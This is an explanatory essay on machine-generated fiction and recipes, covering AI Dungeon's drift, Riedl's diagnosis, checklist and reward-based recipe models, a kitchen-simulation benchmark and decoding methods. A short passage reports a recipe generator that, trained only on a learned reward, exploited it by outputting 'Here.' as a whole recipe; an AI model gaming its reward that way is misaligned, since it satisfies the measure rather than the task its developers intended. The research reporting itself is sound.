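# Machine-generated fiction and the problem of long text without a goal

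## AI Dungeon and what it means for a generated story to have no goal

Automated story generation is the use of a computer program to produce fiction from a small amount of input, such as an opening sentence. The earliest known program dates from 1960 and assembled its story from a hand-written grammar. For decades afterward, researchers hand-coded what each program needed to know about plots and the world. These programs could produce long, coherent plots, but only about the few things their makers had encoded. In the late 2010s the field moved to neural networks that learn from large collections of text. The new programs can write fluently about almost anything, but their stories tend to wander, drop earlier details and contradict themselves as they get longer. This gradual departure from a story's own premise, facts or direction is usually called drift. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech computer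 scientist who had worked on the problem for nearly two decades, told this history in 2021 in The Gradient's *An Introduction to AI Story Generation*.

The best-known program of the newer kind is AI Dungeon, which Nick Walton released in 2019 while a student at Brigham Young University. It is a text adventure, a game that describes a scene, lets the player type an action, and describes the result. In older text adventures, a human author wrote the descriptions beforehand and decided which commands would work, whereas AI Dungeon generates its descriptions during play and accepts any command.

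### One turn of play

Suppose the player is a wizard in a ruin and types "search for another book". The program first rewrites this as a second-person sentence with an angle bracket in front: "> You search for another book."

The odd format comes from the way Walton prepared the system. AI Dungeon runs on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. In 2019 that model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web. GPT-2 could continue a news report or a recipe as readily as an adventure, so Walton fine-tuned it, meaning he trained it further on a much smaller body of text, about 30 megabytes of interactive stories from ChooseYourStory.com. According to the notes to the game's code, AI Dungeon's *AIDungeon2*, he laid out each story as an opening followed by alternating actions and results, with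 an angle bracket before each action. After this training, the model was likely to follow a line that began with a bracket with a paragraph of consequences.

The model keeps nothing from one turn to the next, so the program sends it the story's opening and the most recent exchanges along with each new command. Walton put the number of exchanges at eight, according to the website Big Medium, though *Here Be Dragons*, a short article on the game, gives ten. Every language model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, which limits how much the program can send. *Playing AI Dungeon*, a guide from Latitude, the company Walton later founded, calls this limit "a real, unavoidable constraint".

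The window is measured in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and the model also generates text one token at a time. Given the assembled text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the longer text through the model to get the next.

The program picks each token by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the model's probabilities or an adjusted version of them. It could take the likeliest token each time, but GPT-2 then tends to repeat itself. Repetition was "a big problem with GPT-2", especially at low settings of randomness, Walton told Harris (2020) in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2*. The probabilities can be adjusted through temperature. A low value favors the likeliest tokens still more, while a high value gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Latitude gives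 0.8 as a common default and warns that too high a value produces gibberish. Another adjustment, top-K, restricts the draw to the K likeliest tokens. Walton also penalized words that had already appeared. After a paragraph or so, the program stops, trims any unfinished sentence, prints the rest and waits for the player.

A conventional text adventure keeps track of the story state, meaning what is true at a given point in the story, including who is where, who owns what and who knows what. AI Dungeon in these years stored no inventory, map or plot. *2019*, an essay in the 50 Years of Text Games series on the history of the form, summarizes the process as "Words went in, and new words came out." It adds that a programmer could easily add an inventory to an older game but could hardly add one to AI Dungeon. If the wizard's staff is still in his hand ten sentences later, that is because the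 word "staff" is in the text and people in the stories GPT-2 learned from tend to go on holding what they hold.

### Three versions in fourteen months

Walton had recently started playing Dungeons & Dragons, in which a human referee, the dungeon master, improvises what happens in response to whatever the players try. He wanted a program to do the referee's job, and built the first version at a hackathon, a short programming contest, in the spring of 2019. 50 Years of Text Games dates the launch to April 15, but Walton told Harris that the hackathon was in March and the release in May. This version used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the player chose from a menu of generated actions. People wrote only the first couple of sentences and the action verbs, according to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created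 with GPT-2* (2019).

The results were close to nonsense. One game opens with the player entering a dungeon in search of "the evil necromancer who killed your family". Two turns later, the text is about someone named Meg and an attack with a slice of bread, and the necromancer has not come up again. Walton wrote at the time that there was "still a ways to go" before AI could replace a dungeon master.

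In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. Walton fine-tuned it on the ChooseYourStory texts, replaced the menu with a box where players could type anything, and put the result online in December as AI Dungeon 2. It had 100,000 players within a week and a million by February. In June 2020 his company, Latitude, began offering subscribers a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. By August the game had more than a million players a month, according to Walton's figures in *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (Publishers Weekly, 2020).

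Latitude also added a way for players to pin facts and, later that year, a detector for completed quests. Both worked on the text going into the model or coming out of it, and neither added a simulation of the story's world.

### The book of essence

50 Years of Text Games prints the beginning of a game played on the December 2019 version. In the opening, which a human wrote, you are Ragnar, a wizard in the kingdom of Larion, with a staff and a spellbook. After a long journey you have reached a ruin, where you hope to find the book of essence, "a mystical spellbook of great power". You look around and see that the book is there, "but...". The scene has a clearly stated aim, and the model has to complete the unfinished sentence.

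In the completion, fire has destroyed the book. That is a reasonable setback to follow the "but", and a human writer might well burn the prize on the first page to tell a story about who burned it. Ragnar complains that "they" have done this to him, but nobody in the rest of the extract finds out who they are.

The player types a command to search for another book. Ragnar comes back the next day and finds a small leather-bound one, almost exactly like the book he wanted but much older. The player has him read it, but it is written in a language that no human could understand. These two turns introduce good complications, an older double of the lost book and a text that needs a translator, but the story doesn't develop either one.

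Next the player adds a line of narration in which Ragnar's mind starts to vibrate with an alien frequency. The model's first continuation leaves him so weak and tired that "you don't even know why you're doing what you're doing right now". The player rejects this and asks for another, in which Ragnar feels stronger than ever before and decides that this must be what the book meant when it said he had magical powers. But he could not read the book, and he has been a wizard since the first sentence. This is a consistency error, a passage that contradicts something the story has already established. If the scene loses its aim at any one point, it is here rather than at the fire, because the quest drops out of sight. The substitute book has become a source of superpowers, and the book of essence no longer affects what happens.

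The player has Ragnar try to fly. Ragnar falls straight to the ground, then tries again and succeeds, all within two sentences. Neither the failure nor the success changes his situation.

The player then reintroduces the goal with a command to use magic to rebuild the ruined library and regenerate the Book of Essence. In the reply, Ragnar rebuilds the library, takes care not to destroy any books, and puts everything back where it belongs. The reply leaves out the Book of Essence, the one object the story was about, even though the command directly before it had named the book.

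A short memory does not explain this case. The player made only five entries, so if the program sent the opening and the last eight exchanges, as Walton described, the model's input still included every word about the quest at the end. Even if the program sent a shorter history, the final command contained the book's name.

The same essay has an extract from a GPT-3 game with the same quest. The player knocks at a locked door and tells the library's guard, who answers from behind it, about the book of essence. The guard asks why he wants the book, and the player says he is a humble seeker of knowledge. The guard then proposes a game of chess, and if the player wins, he may try to take the book. Each exchange concerns the quest, and the player now has an obstacle and a way past it. The improvement is clear, but the extract breaks off as the guard goes to get the board, so it only shows the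 model staying on its subject for a few paragraphs. It doesn't show whether the chess game would have ended, or whether the book would have mattered once won. It is also a single extract, chosen for an essay about how much better the models had become.

### Janelle Shane's picnic

In the months between Walton's first two versions, a neuroscience student named Nathan Whitmore made a similar game, GPT-2 Adventure. According to Engadget's *Things get weird when a neural net is trained on text adventure games* (2019), he took the idea from a game in the novel *Ender's Game* that responds to its player, and he fine-tuned GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing the 1970s classics Zork and Colossal Cave Adventure. He told Digital Trends that you can give GPT-2 the player's location and action and have it predict the text that follows, "which is the consequence of that action".

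Janelle Shane, a researcher who writes the blog AI Weirdness, played AI Dungeon in September 2019 and found that events followed only loosely from her actions. She began the game floating in space, looked up, and was in a maze. She walked north and met a troll beside a chasm with a rainbow across it. A command about the rainbow put her in a large room. When she checked her inventory, the game displayed "done", then a message that there was interesting loot here, then one that she was in "the bag case". After she mentioned a giraffe, the story included one, which she could put in her backpack. To get out of trouble, she would type a line from a recipe about combining butter and sugars in a large bowl, and the scene would usually change.

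All of this is to be expected from a game without a story state, but Shane also made a less obvious observation. Without a mission, she wrote, the caves and chasms "begin to blend into one another", so she gave herself missions, "and that helps". One was to put together a picnic. After many commands to check for food, she had a lunch and a clove of garlic that belonged to a horse, who agreed to come along. Another was to build a website, which went well until a unicorn stole her laptop. She recommended that her readers give themselves missions too.

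This is only one player's impression. The missions gave Shane a reason to care about the next room, but the world presumably stayed as inconsistent as before, since deciding on a picnic cannot have stopped the rooms from changing and she does not report that it did.

### Three goals and two failures

A character, a player and the storyteller can each have a goal in a story like this. Ragnar wants the book of essence, which is a character's goal. Shane wanted a picnic, and whoever was playing Ragnar briefly wanted to see whether he could fly, both of which are players' goals. A narrative goal is an outcome or effect that the storyteller works toward. Riedl, in The Gradient, cannot give firm criteria for what makes a sequence of events a story, but his strongest candidate is that somebody has arranged the events "to have a particular effect on an audience".

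A storyteller's goal may be the opposite of what the characters want. Universe, a 1980s program that planned soap operas, worked from goals such as "churn two lovers", which meant finding a way to make a couple unhappy. Neither lover could have that goal, because it makes sense only for someone outside the story who is thinking about the audience.

Characters' goals are the easy kind to supply, because a writer can put them in the opening. A set of openings published with the 2019 model's weights, on Hugging Face at *gpt2-aidungeon2-gguf*, includes a rogue who longs for a mythic scepter and a knight on his way to free a lady from an orc. These goals are only text, though, and characters easily abandon them. In a game that *Here Be Dragons* describes, roadside bandits hand over their sword because the player's character asks for it.

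The player's goal is a more serious complication, because it can give the story its direction. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives a game about a musical troupe of orcs as his example of AI Dungeon at its best. Big Medium prints a coherent extract from a game with that plot. A goblin asks to join an orc band; the orcs, tired of fighting, take him on as a drummer; he forms a troupe, teaches them the flute, trains new recruits and takes everyone to a festival, where they impress the Emperor. The model generated the drumming, but the player typed almost everything after it that gives the story a direction, including the troupe, the flute lessons, the recruits and the festival. Players could also undo, retry and edit any reply. Mitchell (2022) writes in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* that this made the experience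 much closer to that of a co-author than of a reader or a player. A good AI Dungeon transcript is therefore weak evidence about the model unless one knows who wrote which lines and how many replies the player discarded.

A long text can contradict what it has already established, or it can lack a goal to develop toward. Both problems damage global coherence, which is how well the whole text fits together into one development. Both can occur even when the text has local coherence, meaning that each sentence follows sensibly from the few before it. The two problems are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can occur alone. A detective novel whose hero has blue eyes in chapter two and brown eyes in chapter twelve may still be progressing toward its solution, while Ragnar's second attempt at flight is consistent with the earlier story but does not move it toward anything.

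A sample game on the Hugging Face page both contradicts itself and makes no progress toward a goal. Enoch, a banished mutant with scales and a snake's tongue, arrives in a town and says he is looking for a new home. The townspeople admire his scales. He asks them for a job, gives them his contact information, goes to a pub, asks for a job again and orders a beer, which the bartender refuses to serve to a mutant. In the pub Enoch also says that a mutation makes him invisible to normal eyes, although the townspeople have just seen him. An editor could remove the contradiction by cutting that line, but Enoch would still be no closer to finding a home.

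Branwen and Walton both seem to have distinguished a lack of memory from a lack of direction. Branwen lists poor memory and the inability to plan as separate limitations of the models, and his example of poor memory is characters who change sex in the middle of a scene. Walton's verdict on AI Dungeon 2, which Big Medium quotes from an online discussion, was only about direction: "There's no long term plot or deep human themes in this."

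### Riedl's diagnosis

Why should a program that writes such plausible paragraphs have no plot? Riedl's answer is that language models are "backward-looking instead of forward-looking". They generate each token from the tokens before it, so nothing guarantees that the text will drive toward a particular point. In symbols, the probability that a model gives to a text of n tokens is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

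where each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. No factor depends on anything that comes later. Forgetting is a further problem in Riedl's account. As a story grows, its early parts fall outside the context window, or the model gives them less weight than recent text. He grants that GPT-2 and GPT-3, with their larger windows, had made the second problem milder. On the first he gives no ground: a language model by itself cannot make sure that it is building toward something in the future, "except by accident".

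If this is right, more memory should reduce contradictions but not aimlessness. A sense of direction would have to come from something other than next-token prediction, such as a plan or a player's own goal.

Riedl's claim is strong, and the formula does not prove it. The probability of any text can be written in this form, including that of a novel whose author knew the last line before writing the first. The open question is whether a model also works out something about where the story is going when it predicts the next token. The people who wrote its training texts often knew their endings, and a model that learned to use this would predict their words better. Riedl argued in 2021 from the design of these systems and the output of models far weaker than today's, and he offered no experiment on this point. His claim can be tested. If larger models with longer context windows work toward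 endings that nobody has given them, and do so too regularly for chance to explain, he was wrong about the cause.

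## Recipes: the same failure in a short text

Unlike most stories, a recipe states its goal in the title and lists what the cook must use, and anyone with a kitchen can check whether the steps produce the dish. Recipes are also short. *RecipeGPT* (Lee, Prasetyo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 98.6 percent of the recipes in a collection of about a million fit into 512 tokens. GPT-2 could therefore have the whole recipe, title included, in its context window at every step, so if it still loses track of the dish, the cause is not a lack of space.

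A recipe's goal comes from outside the program, unlike a story's. Recipes therefore test whether a program can keep to a goal it is given, but not whether it can come up with one.

### Janelle Shane's cookbooks

Janelle Shane had been generating recipes for more than three years when she went looking for a picnic in AI Dungeon. Scientific American traces her interest to someone else's list of generated recipes, which called for shredded bourbon and chopped water. In 2016 she trained a network on a six-year-old laptop and published the results in *The Silicon Gourmet* on AI Weirdness. The network wrote one character at a time and could take in only 65 characters at once, so by the time it reached the instructions, the title was no longer in its input. One recipe has pears in its title, lists bones or bread, flour, vinegar, lime juice and eggs, and starts by telling the cook to brown salmon.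 It still has the general shape of a recipe, in that the cook covers the dish with plastic wrap before chilling it and serves it near the end.

The drift is easier to follow in "Chocolate Baked And Serves", a recipe from AI Weirdness' *In Which the neural network gets bored halfway through making cookies*. Its ingredients would suit a cookie, except for a cup of "horseradish or sour cream". The first steps are to mix and spread them, but the later ones are to cool the "pastry tuna", add shrimp to the brownie cubes, combine the squid ingredients and finish with chicken broth. A likely cause is the network's very short memory.

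More examples did not solve the problem. After training on about 30,000 recipes, Shane's network produced very few that a cook could attempt (*Three bad recipes generated by neural network*, AI Weirdness). A different program, with a memory of 40 characters, wrote a recipe that lists sugar twice and begins "Combine sugar and sugar and sprinkle with the sugar" (AI Weirdness, 2018). Shane explained in a 2019 AI Weirdness post that with so short a memory, the program could not track how often it had already added sugar.

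GPT-2 removed that limit. When Shane prompted it for a Black Forest cake, the ingredients and quantities were reasonable and the text stayed on the subject of cake. But she wrote on AI Weirdness in January 2020 that some versions called for kneading the batter and one suggested pouring it into a toaster. The results were stranger when the title was unusual. The recipe for "Crock Pot Cold Water" lists water, cornstarch, sugar, baking powder and vanilla, but the instructions include whipping butter and lard, which are not on the list.

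About a week later she fine-tuned GPT-2 on more than 800 vintage American recipes, many of them involving gelatin. The generated recipes left out listed ingredients and introduced unlisted ones, and a crabmeat dish twice told the cook to "remove all internal rinds". Adjusting the randomness didn't help. At low settings the model repeated a few recipes, with a different key step or ingredient missing each time, and at high settings it called for golf balls. Shane's explanation on AI Weirdness was that the model had a terrible memory and "doesn't know what's important". Poor memory is hard to accept as a reason in texts this short, and not knowing what's important fits the toaster much better.

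With GPT-3, the recipes stopped being funny. Shane called them "boringly plausible" in AI Weirdness' *recipe reviews*, and the one for Black Forest cake would probably produce a cake.

### The neural checklist

In the year of Shane's first recipes, *Globally Coherent Text Generation with Neural Checklist Models* (Kiddon, Zettlemoyer and Choi, 2016) introduced a network that recorded which ingredients it had used. It builds on a recurrent network, a kind of language model that reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what it has read, called the hidden state, h. The model also receives the recipe's title as its goal and the ingredient list as its agenda, with each ingredient represented by a vector, a list of numbers learned in training.

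The checklist, a, holds one number between 0 and 1 for each ingredient, which is the estimated probability that the text has already introduced it. All the numbers start at 0. The model then goes through four operations for each token:

1. From h, it computes three probabilities that add up to 1: that the next token is an ordinary word (f_lm), the first mention of an ingredient (f_new), or another mention of one already in use (f_used).
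2. It compares h with the ingredients that are still available, scaling each one by 1 − a so that used ones count for little. This gives a set of attention weights, α_new, which add up to 1 and show how strongly each ingredient fits here as a new item. A second comparison, scaled by a, gives the weights for used items.
3. It mixes the three sources into one output vector, o = f_lm · c_lm + f_new · c_new + f_used · c_used. Here c_lm comes from the language model, and c_new and c_used are averages of the ingredient vectors under the two sets of weights. A last calculation turns o into a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
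4. It updates the checklist by adding f_new · α_new to a.

Suppose the dish is pico de gallo, the ingredients are tomatoes, onion and lime, and the text so far is "Place tomatoes in a bowl. Dice the". The numbers are invented. The checklist is (0.9, 0, 0), so the available shares are (0.1, 1, 1). Tomatoes and onion are equally good things to dice, so let both score 1.5 for their match with the hidden state, and lime 0.5. Multiplying these scores by the available shares gives 0.15, 1.5 and 0.5. The model doubles these (2 was the researchers' setting for recipes), takes the exponential of each, and divides by the total. The attention weights are 0.06 for tomatoes, 0.83 for onion and 0.11 for lime, and the difference between tomatoes and onion is due entirely to the checklist.

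Now let f_lm be 0.10, f_new 0.85 and f_used 0.05. Including the small contribution from used items, the output vector is 71 percent onion, 10 percent lime, 9 percent tomatoes and 10 percent ordinary language model, so "onion" is the likely next word. The checklist moves to (0.95, 0.71, 0.10). Lime is now one-tenth checked off although the text has not mentioned it, because the update uses the model's estimate, not the word it wrote. Such errors could accumulate on a long list.

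Kiddon and her colleagues trained the model on 82,590 recipes. They also gave it hints about where real cooks mention ingredients, which they found by automatically matching words in each recipe to its ingredient list. A second version, Checklist+, rewrote any recipe that left out an ingredient, giving more weight to the missing ones. Five people rated each of 100 recipes on how well it made the intended dish.

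| Method | Listed ingredients used | Unlisted ingredients per recipe | Makes the dish (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network without a checklist | 26.9% | 2.0 | 3.61 |
| Copying the most similar existing recipe | 40.0% | 4.2 | 3.36 |
| Checklist | 67.9% | 0.6 | 3.94 |
| Checklist+ | 83.4% | 0.8 | 4.10 |
| Human-written recipe | not given | not given | 4.34 |

Much of the gain depended on the hints. Without them, the checklist model used only 38.9 percent of the listed ingredients.

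The sample recipes also show problems that the percentages don't measure. Given a turkey and broccoli casserole topped with biscuits, the network without a checklist writes steps for cooking the broccoli, making a white sauce and serving it, but leaves out the turkey and biscuits. Checklist+ uses every ingredient and includes a baking step, but its recipe stirs the biscuits into the mixture instead of putting them on top. Its cheesecake recipe uses all six ingredients but has a baking time of 30 minutes, compared with an hour and a half in the human recipe.

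### Rewarding a sensible order

A recipe can use every ingredient but in an order that doesn't work. In *Discourse-Aware Neural Rewards for Coherent Text Generation*, Bosselut, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2018) tried to teach order through rewards. They first trained a "teacher" network on human recipes in forward and reverse order. The network learned to represent the two versions as differently as possible. It treated each sentence as an unordered bag of words, so it could distinguish the versions only by the order of their sentences.

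The teacher then scored recipes from a separate generator:

reward = similarity to the human recipe − similarity to the human recipe in reverse

The better of two scoring methods scored each sentence together with its neighbors, so a bad ending did not lower the score of a good opening. For every dish, the generator produced one recipe by sampling and another by always taking the most likely token. If the sampled recipe earned the higher reward, training made it more probable.

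When trained on this reward alone, the generator learned to exploit the teacher. Its entire recipe for chili grits, a dish with seven ingredients, was "Here." The researchers therefore kept some ordinary next-word training, weighted 0.03 against 0.97 for the reward.

For the human comparison, the researchers also added a reward for sharing phrases with the human recipe. Judges preferred the combined system's ordering of actions to that of a generator trained only to predict the next word, by 45.3 percent to 37.7, with the rest ties. For dishes whose human recipe ran past 100 words, the gap widened to 48.3 against 36.7. But a generator rewarded only for using the same words as the human recipe did about as well on order as the combined system, with 41.0 percent against 40.3 overall and 43.3 against 44.2 on the long recipes, so there is little evidence that the teacher itself helped. The teacher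 also favored common sequences of steps, which is a drawback for an unusual dish.

A more direct approach is to decide the order before writing. Liu, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Recipe Generation with Content Planning*, trained a planner to predict a series of stages, such as mixing, cooking and serving, from the title and ingredients. A classifier then shifted the choice among GPT-2's five most likely next tokens toward those that suited the current stage. Only 39 percent of the predicted stages matched the human recipe's stage in the same position, though two good recipes for the same dish can easily differ. The system still beat earlier recipe generators in both automatic and human evaluations. The plan guides the text only coarsely, since "cooking" covers both frying and boiling.

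### Counting ingredients

Lee and her colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to create RecipeGPT and measured how well the steps of a recipe matched its ingredient list. They divided the number of ingredients found in both the list and the steps by the number found in either. Generated recipes scored 0.53 and human ones 0.49. Human writers sometimes wrote "combine all ingredients", which lowers the score because it names none of them, so scoring above the human level does not show that a recipe is better.

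*NEUROLOGIC DECODING* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) splits the measure into coverage, which is the share of listed ingredients that the recipe uses, and the number of unlisted ingredients it adds, as a percentage of the number listed. The method leaves RecipeGPT unchanged and alters only the search for the next token. It extends several partial recipes at once and drops any that names a forbidden ingredient. It also keeps candidates that have covered different parts of the list, so that the search does not end up with only recipes that use the easy ingredients. Compared with a standard search for the most probable text, coverage rose from 86.5 to 95.8 percent, and added ingredients fell from 14.3 to 0.6 percent.

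If the steps use an ingredient that isn't on the list, the recipe has a consistency error. Leaving out a listed ingredient is closer to losing the goal, because the text has not done something it had to do. Counting invented and missing ingredients does not catch other errors in the steps, such as pouring the batter into a toaster.

### What still goes wrong

Newer models have an advantage with familiar dishes, because people have already worked out the recipes. *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (Kvapil and Fajčík, 2025) examines 20 recipes by Mixtral, an older model, each chosen as the best of five attempts. Annotators looked for the 247 ingredients in 18 online recipes per dish and found all but eight, which turned up in a further search. Kvapil and Fajčík conjecture that Mixtral uses only ingredients it saw in training. This goes beyond the evidence, because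 one of the eight was black beans in chili con carne, and finding that combination online is weak evidence of where Mixtral got it. But the result does suggest that a model can write a plausible ingredient list without working out what the dish requires.

Less familiar dishes should be a harder test. Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026), in *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, asked eight openly available models to adapt dishes to other countries' cuisines, with each model using only the ingredients it had listed. All eight had trouble using their own lists, and for some the share of properly used ingredients fell below 20 percent. The settings may have made this worse, because the researchers penalized repeated tokens, and naming an ingredient in the steps repeats tokens from the list.

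*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, June 2026) put the strongest models in these recipe studies through a stricter test. It gave six models 100 cooking tasks and ran the resulting plans in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 kinds of object. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 error-free plans. GPT-5.4 had 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 11.

The models had to write commands for an agent that can hold one object at a time, so these figures do not mean that 83 percent of current recipes would fail at home. Many plans failed because the agent reached for an egg while holding a bowl, which a human cook would put down without being told. The more worrying faults did not stop the plan. The agent reused a cutting board after raw meat, or left the stove on after the meal was ready. Such faults appeared in 29 of Claude's plans, 32 of Gemini's and 56 of GPT-5.4's. For recipes in prose, *Losses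 that Cook* (2026) lists similar risks, including missing allergens, unsafe handling and implausible cooking times.

GPT-5.4 produced 13 error-free plans at baseline and 54 when prompted to predict the effects of each action, check for hazards and revise before going on. In one baseline plan, the agent handled raw bacon and then bread without washing its hands. With the checks, it handled the bread first and turned off the stove.

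The two parts of this prompt fixed different problems. Tracking the state of the kitchen cut blocked actions from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left hidden faults almost unchanged, at 1.13 against 1.11. Safety checks alone halved the hidden faults but made little difference to blocked actions. A correct record of the kitchen keeps a plan from contradicting itself, but the plan still needs a separate check that the dinner will be safe to eat.

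### Why a novel has no ingredient list

A checklist works for a recipe because the required ingredients are known before the writing starts. There are about nine of them, the list stays the same throughout, and a step that mentions an ingredient usually adds it to the dish.

Many of a novel's requirements arise as it is written. If a locked drawer appears in chapter three, readers will expect someone to open it, but nobody could have listed the drawer before the chapter existed. A writer using a checklist for fiction would have to keep adding items while writing.

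Story elements would also be harder to check off than ingredients. With "book of essence" on an agenda, AI Dungeon would probably have mentioned the book when Ragnar rebuilt the library. But for the quest to work, the book had to change what happened next, and word matching, which gave the recipe model its hints, cannot detect that. Timing matters more in stories too. A cook who adds the salt early has still added it, but a detective novel that names the murderer on page two has lost its mystery.

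## How choosing one word at a time lets a story drift

A program that writes fiction has no ingredient list to work through, so it depends on the probabilities the model learned in training and on the rule for picking a token from them, and either can make the story drift.

### What training rewards

Training uses the same product of next-token probabilities that Riedl's criticism rests on. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity called the loss:

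loss = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on text that people wrote. At each position the model receives the true text so far, and the more probability it gives to the token that comes next, the lower the loss. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a half and 4.6 for a hundredth.

Every token has the same weight in this sum. For example, the detective has blue eyes in chapter two, and one token in a later 1,000-token passage gives their color. A model that has kept track might give "blue" a probability of 0.9, and one that has lost track might give it 0.3. The difference in loss is 1.1. If the average loss is 3 per token, the total for the passage is about 3,000, so getting the eye color right lowers it by less than 0.05%. These numbers are invented, but they show how little consistency affects the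 loss. The loss has no separate term for suspense or a good ending, which affect it only as far as they help to predict the next token.

The loss is still a reasonable thing to minimize. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* that minimizing it also minimizes a standard measure of the distance between the model's distribution of texts and the human one. A model that reduced this distance to zero would write novels as coherent as human ones. Real models fall short of that, and an average over tokens doesn't show whether they fall short in punctuation or in plot.

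### Five ways to draw a word

Suppose a story has reached "Ragnar opened the" and the vocabulary has only five words. The table gives the percent chance of drawing each word next under different rules.

| Next word | Unadjusted | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 48.0 | 71.6 | 33.5 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| book | 24.0 | 17.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 25.0 |
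| chest | 16.0 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 18.2 | 16.7 |
| window | 8.0 | 2.0 | 13.7 | 0 | 8.3 |
| tuna | 4.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring them. The probability of "door" rises from 0.48 to 0.716, because its square is 0.23 and the five squares add up to 0.32. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks "door", which is called greedy decoding.

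Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words and rescales their probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. Here "door", "book" and "chest" add up to only 0.88, so the group also includes "window" but not "tuna".

The size of the nucleus changes with the sentence. After "He turned the key in the", the word "lock" might have a probability of 0.95 and be the only candidate, while top-k with k = 3 would still admit two others. When the next word is a new character's name, hundreds of names are reasonable, but top-k would allow only three of them.

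A real model has tens of thousands of tokens like "tuna", each very improbable. If together they have a 4 percent chance of being drawn at every step, a paragraph of 50 tokens has only a 13 percent chance of avoiding them all. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn is possible in the true distribution of human text. This rules out "tuna", but it doesn't rule out giving the detective brown eyes by mistake, since human writers make that slip too.

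### Repetition at one end, incoherence at the other

Holtzman and colleagues had a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.7 percent of the passages ended in a loop, with a phrase appearing at least three times in a row, compared with 0.28 percent of human texts. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once in search of the most probable whole, still produced loops in 28.9 percent of passages.

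Sampling from the unadjusted probabilities almost eliminated loops but made the text hard to follow. Given a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Unadjusted sampling turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who talk about lunch.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Human text scored 12.4, greedy text 1.5 and unadjusted samples 22.7. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 came close to human text in both perplexity, at 13.1, and repetition, with loops in 0.36 percent of passages. But its continuation of a report on stranded whales still drifted into writing about birds, which shows that text can change the subject even when its average perplexity is close to that of human text.

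Human writing is not the most probable writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because people avoid stating the obvious, so they repeatedly use less likely, more informative words. A program that always chooses likely words therefore departs from human writing, even if its probabilities are accurate.

In *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), See, Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on stories from a Reddit writing forum. They then generated 150-word stories while varying k, the number of most likely words the model can choose from at each step, from 1 to the whole vocabulary. At k = 2, the story is repetitive. The narrator says he has always been a man of the people, then says twice that he has always been a strong man. At k = 1,000, the vocabulary is richer, but the story contradicts itself by describing a plane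 sitting idle at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night.

GPT-2 had trained on 45 times as much text as an earlier story generator, but it repeated itself almost as much when both models chose each word from the same number of most likely words, k. As k rose, the stories began to match human ones in word variety and most other statistics. They still lacked common sense and coherence from one sentence to the next, although See and colleagues judged this by reading samples and ran no human evaluation.

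Another of their tests suggests that GPT-2 could recognize a good sentence order even though it didn't reliably produce one. They took the first 15 sentences of each human story and made 14 altered versions, each with two neighboring sentences swapped. GPT-2 gave the original the highest probability about 98 percent of the time. Swapping neighbors tests local coherence, so the result is not evidence that the model understands plot.

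### How repetition feeds itself

Once a loop starts, it tends to strengthen. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, fed the same sentence up to 100 times to a model about the size of GPT-2. After "I love oranges. I love", the model gives "oranges" a higher probability than after "I love" alone. A single repetition raised the probability of more than 90 percent of tokens, even in sentences made of random words. Further repetitions raised it more, up to a ceiling. The probability rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, which are the sentences that greedy decoding produces.

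The model is very unlikely to have learned to repeat itself from human writers, because consecutive repeated sentences made up only 0.02 percent of its training text. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut, copying whatever followed the same words the last time they appeared. Copying is often right, since a character's name, for example, should stay the same throughout a story. To reduce loops, they trained the model further on artificially repeated sentences, lowering the target probability with each repetition. This worked without making the model worse at prediction.

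Similar repetition can take over a story even when whole sentences don't recur. In *Experimenting with AI Dungeon*, an unedited game, the player is a talking dog on a train to Manchester and refers to a fellow passenger as "the Gamer". The dog leaves the train while the man stays behind, typing. The game's next reply begins "The Gamer says", and so do most of the ones after it. He appears on the platform, then inside a locked bathroom, then on the bus. Repetition is the most likely cause of this consistency error, with each "The Gamer says" making another more probable, so that the man had to be wherever the dog went.

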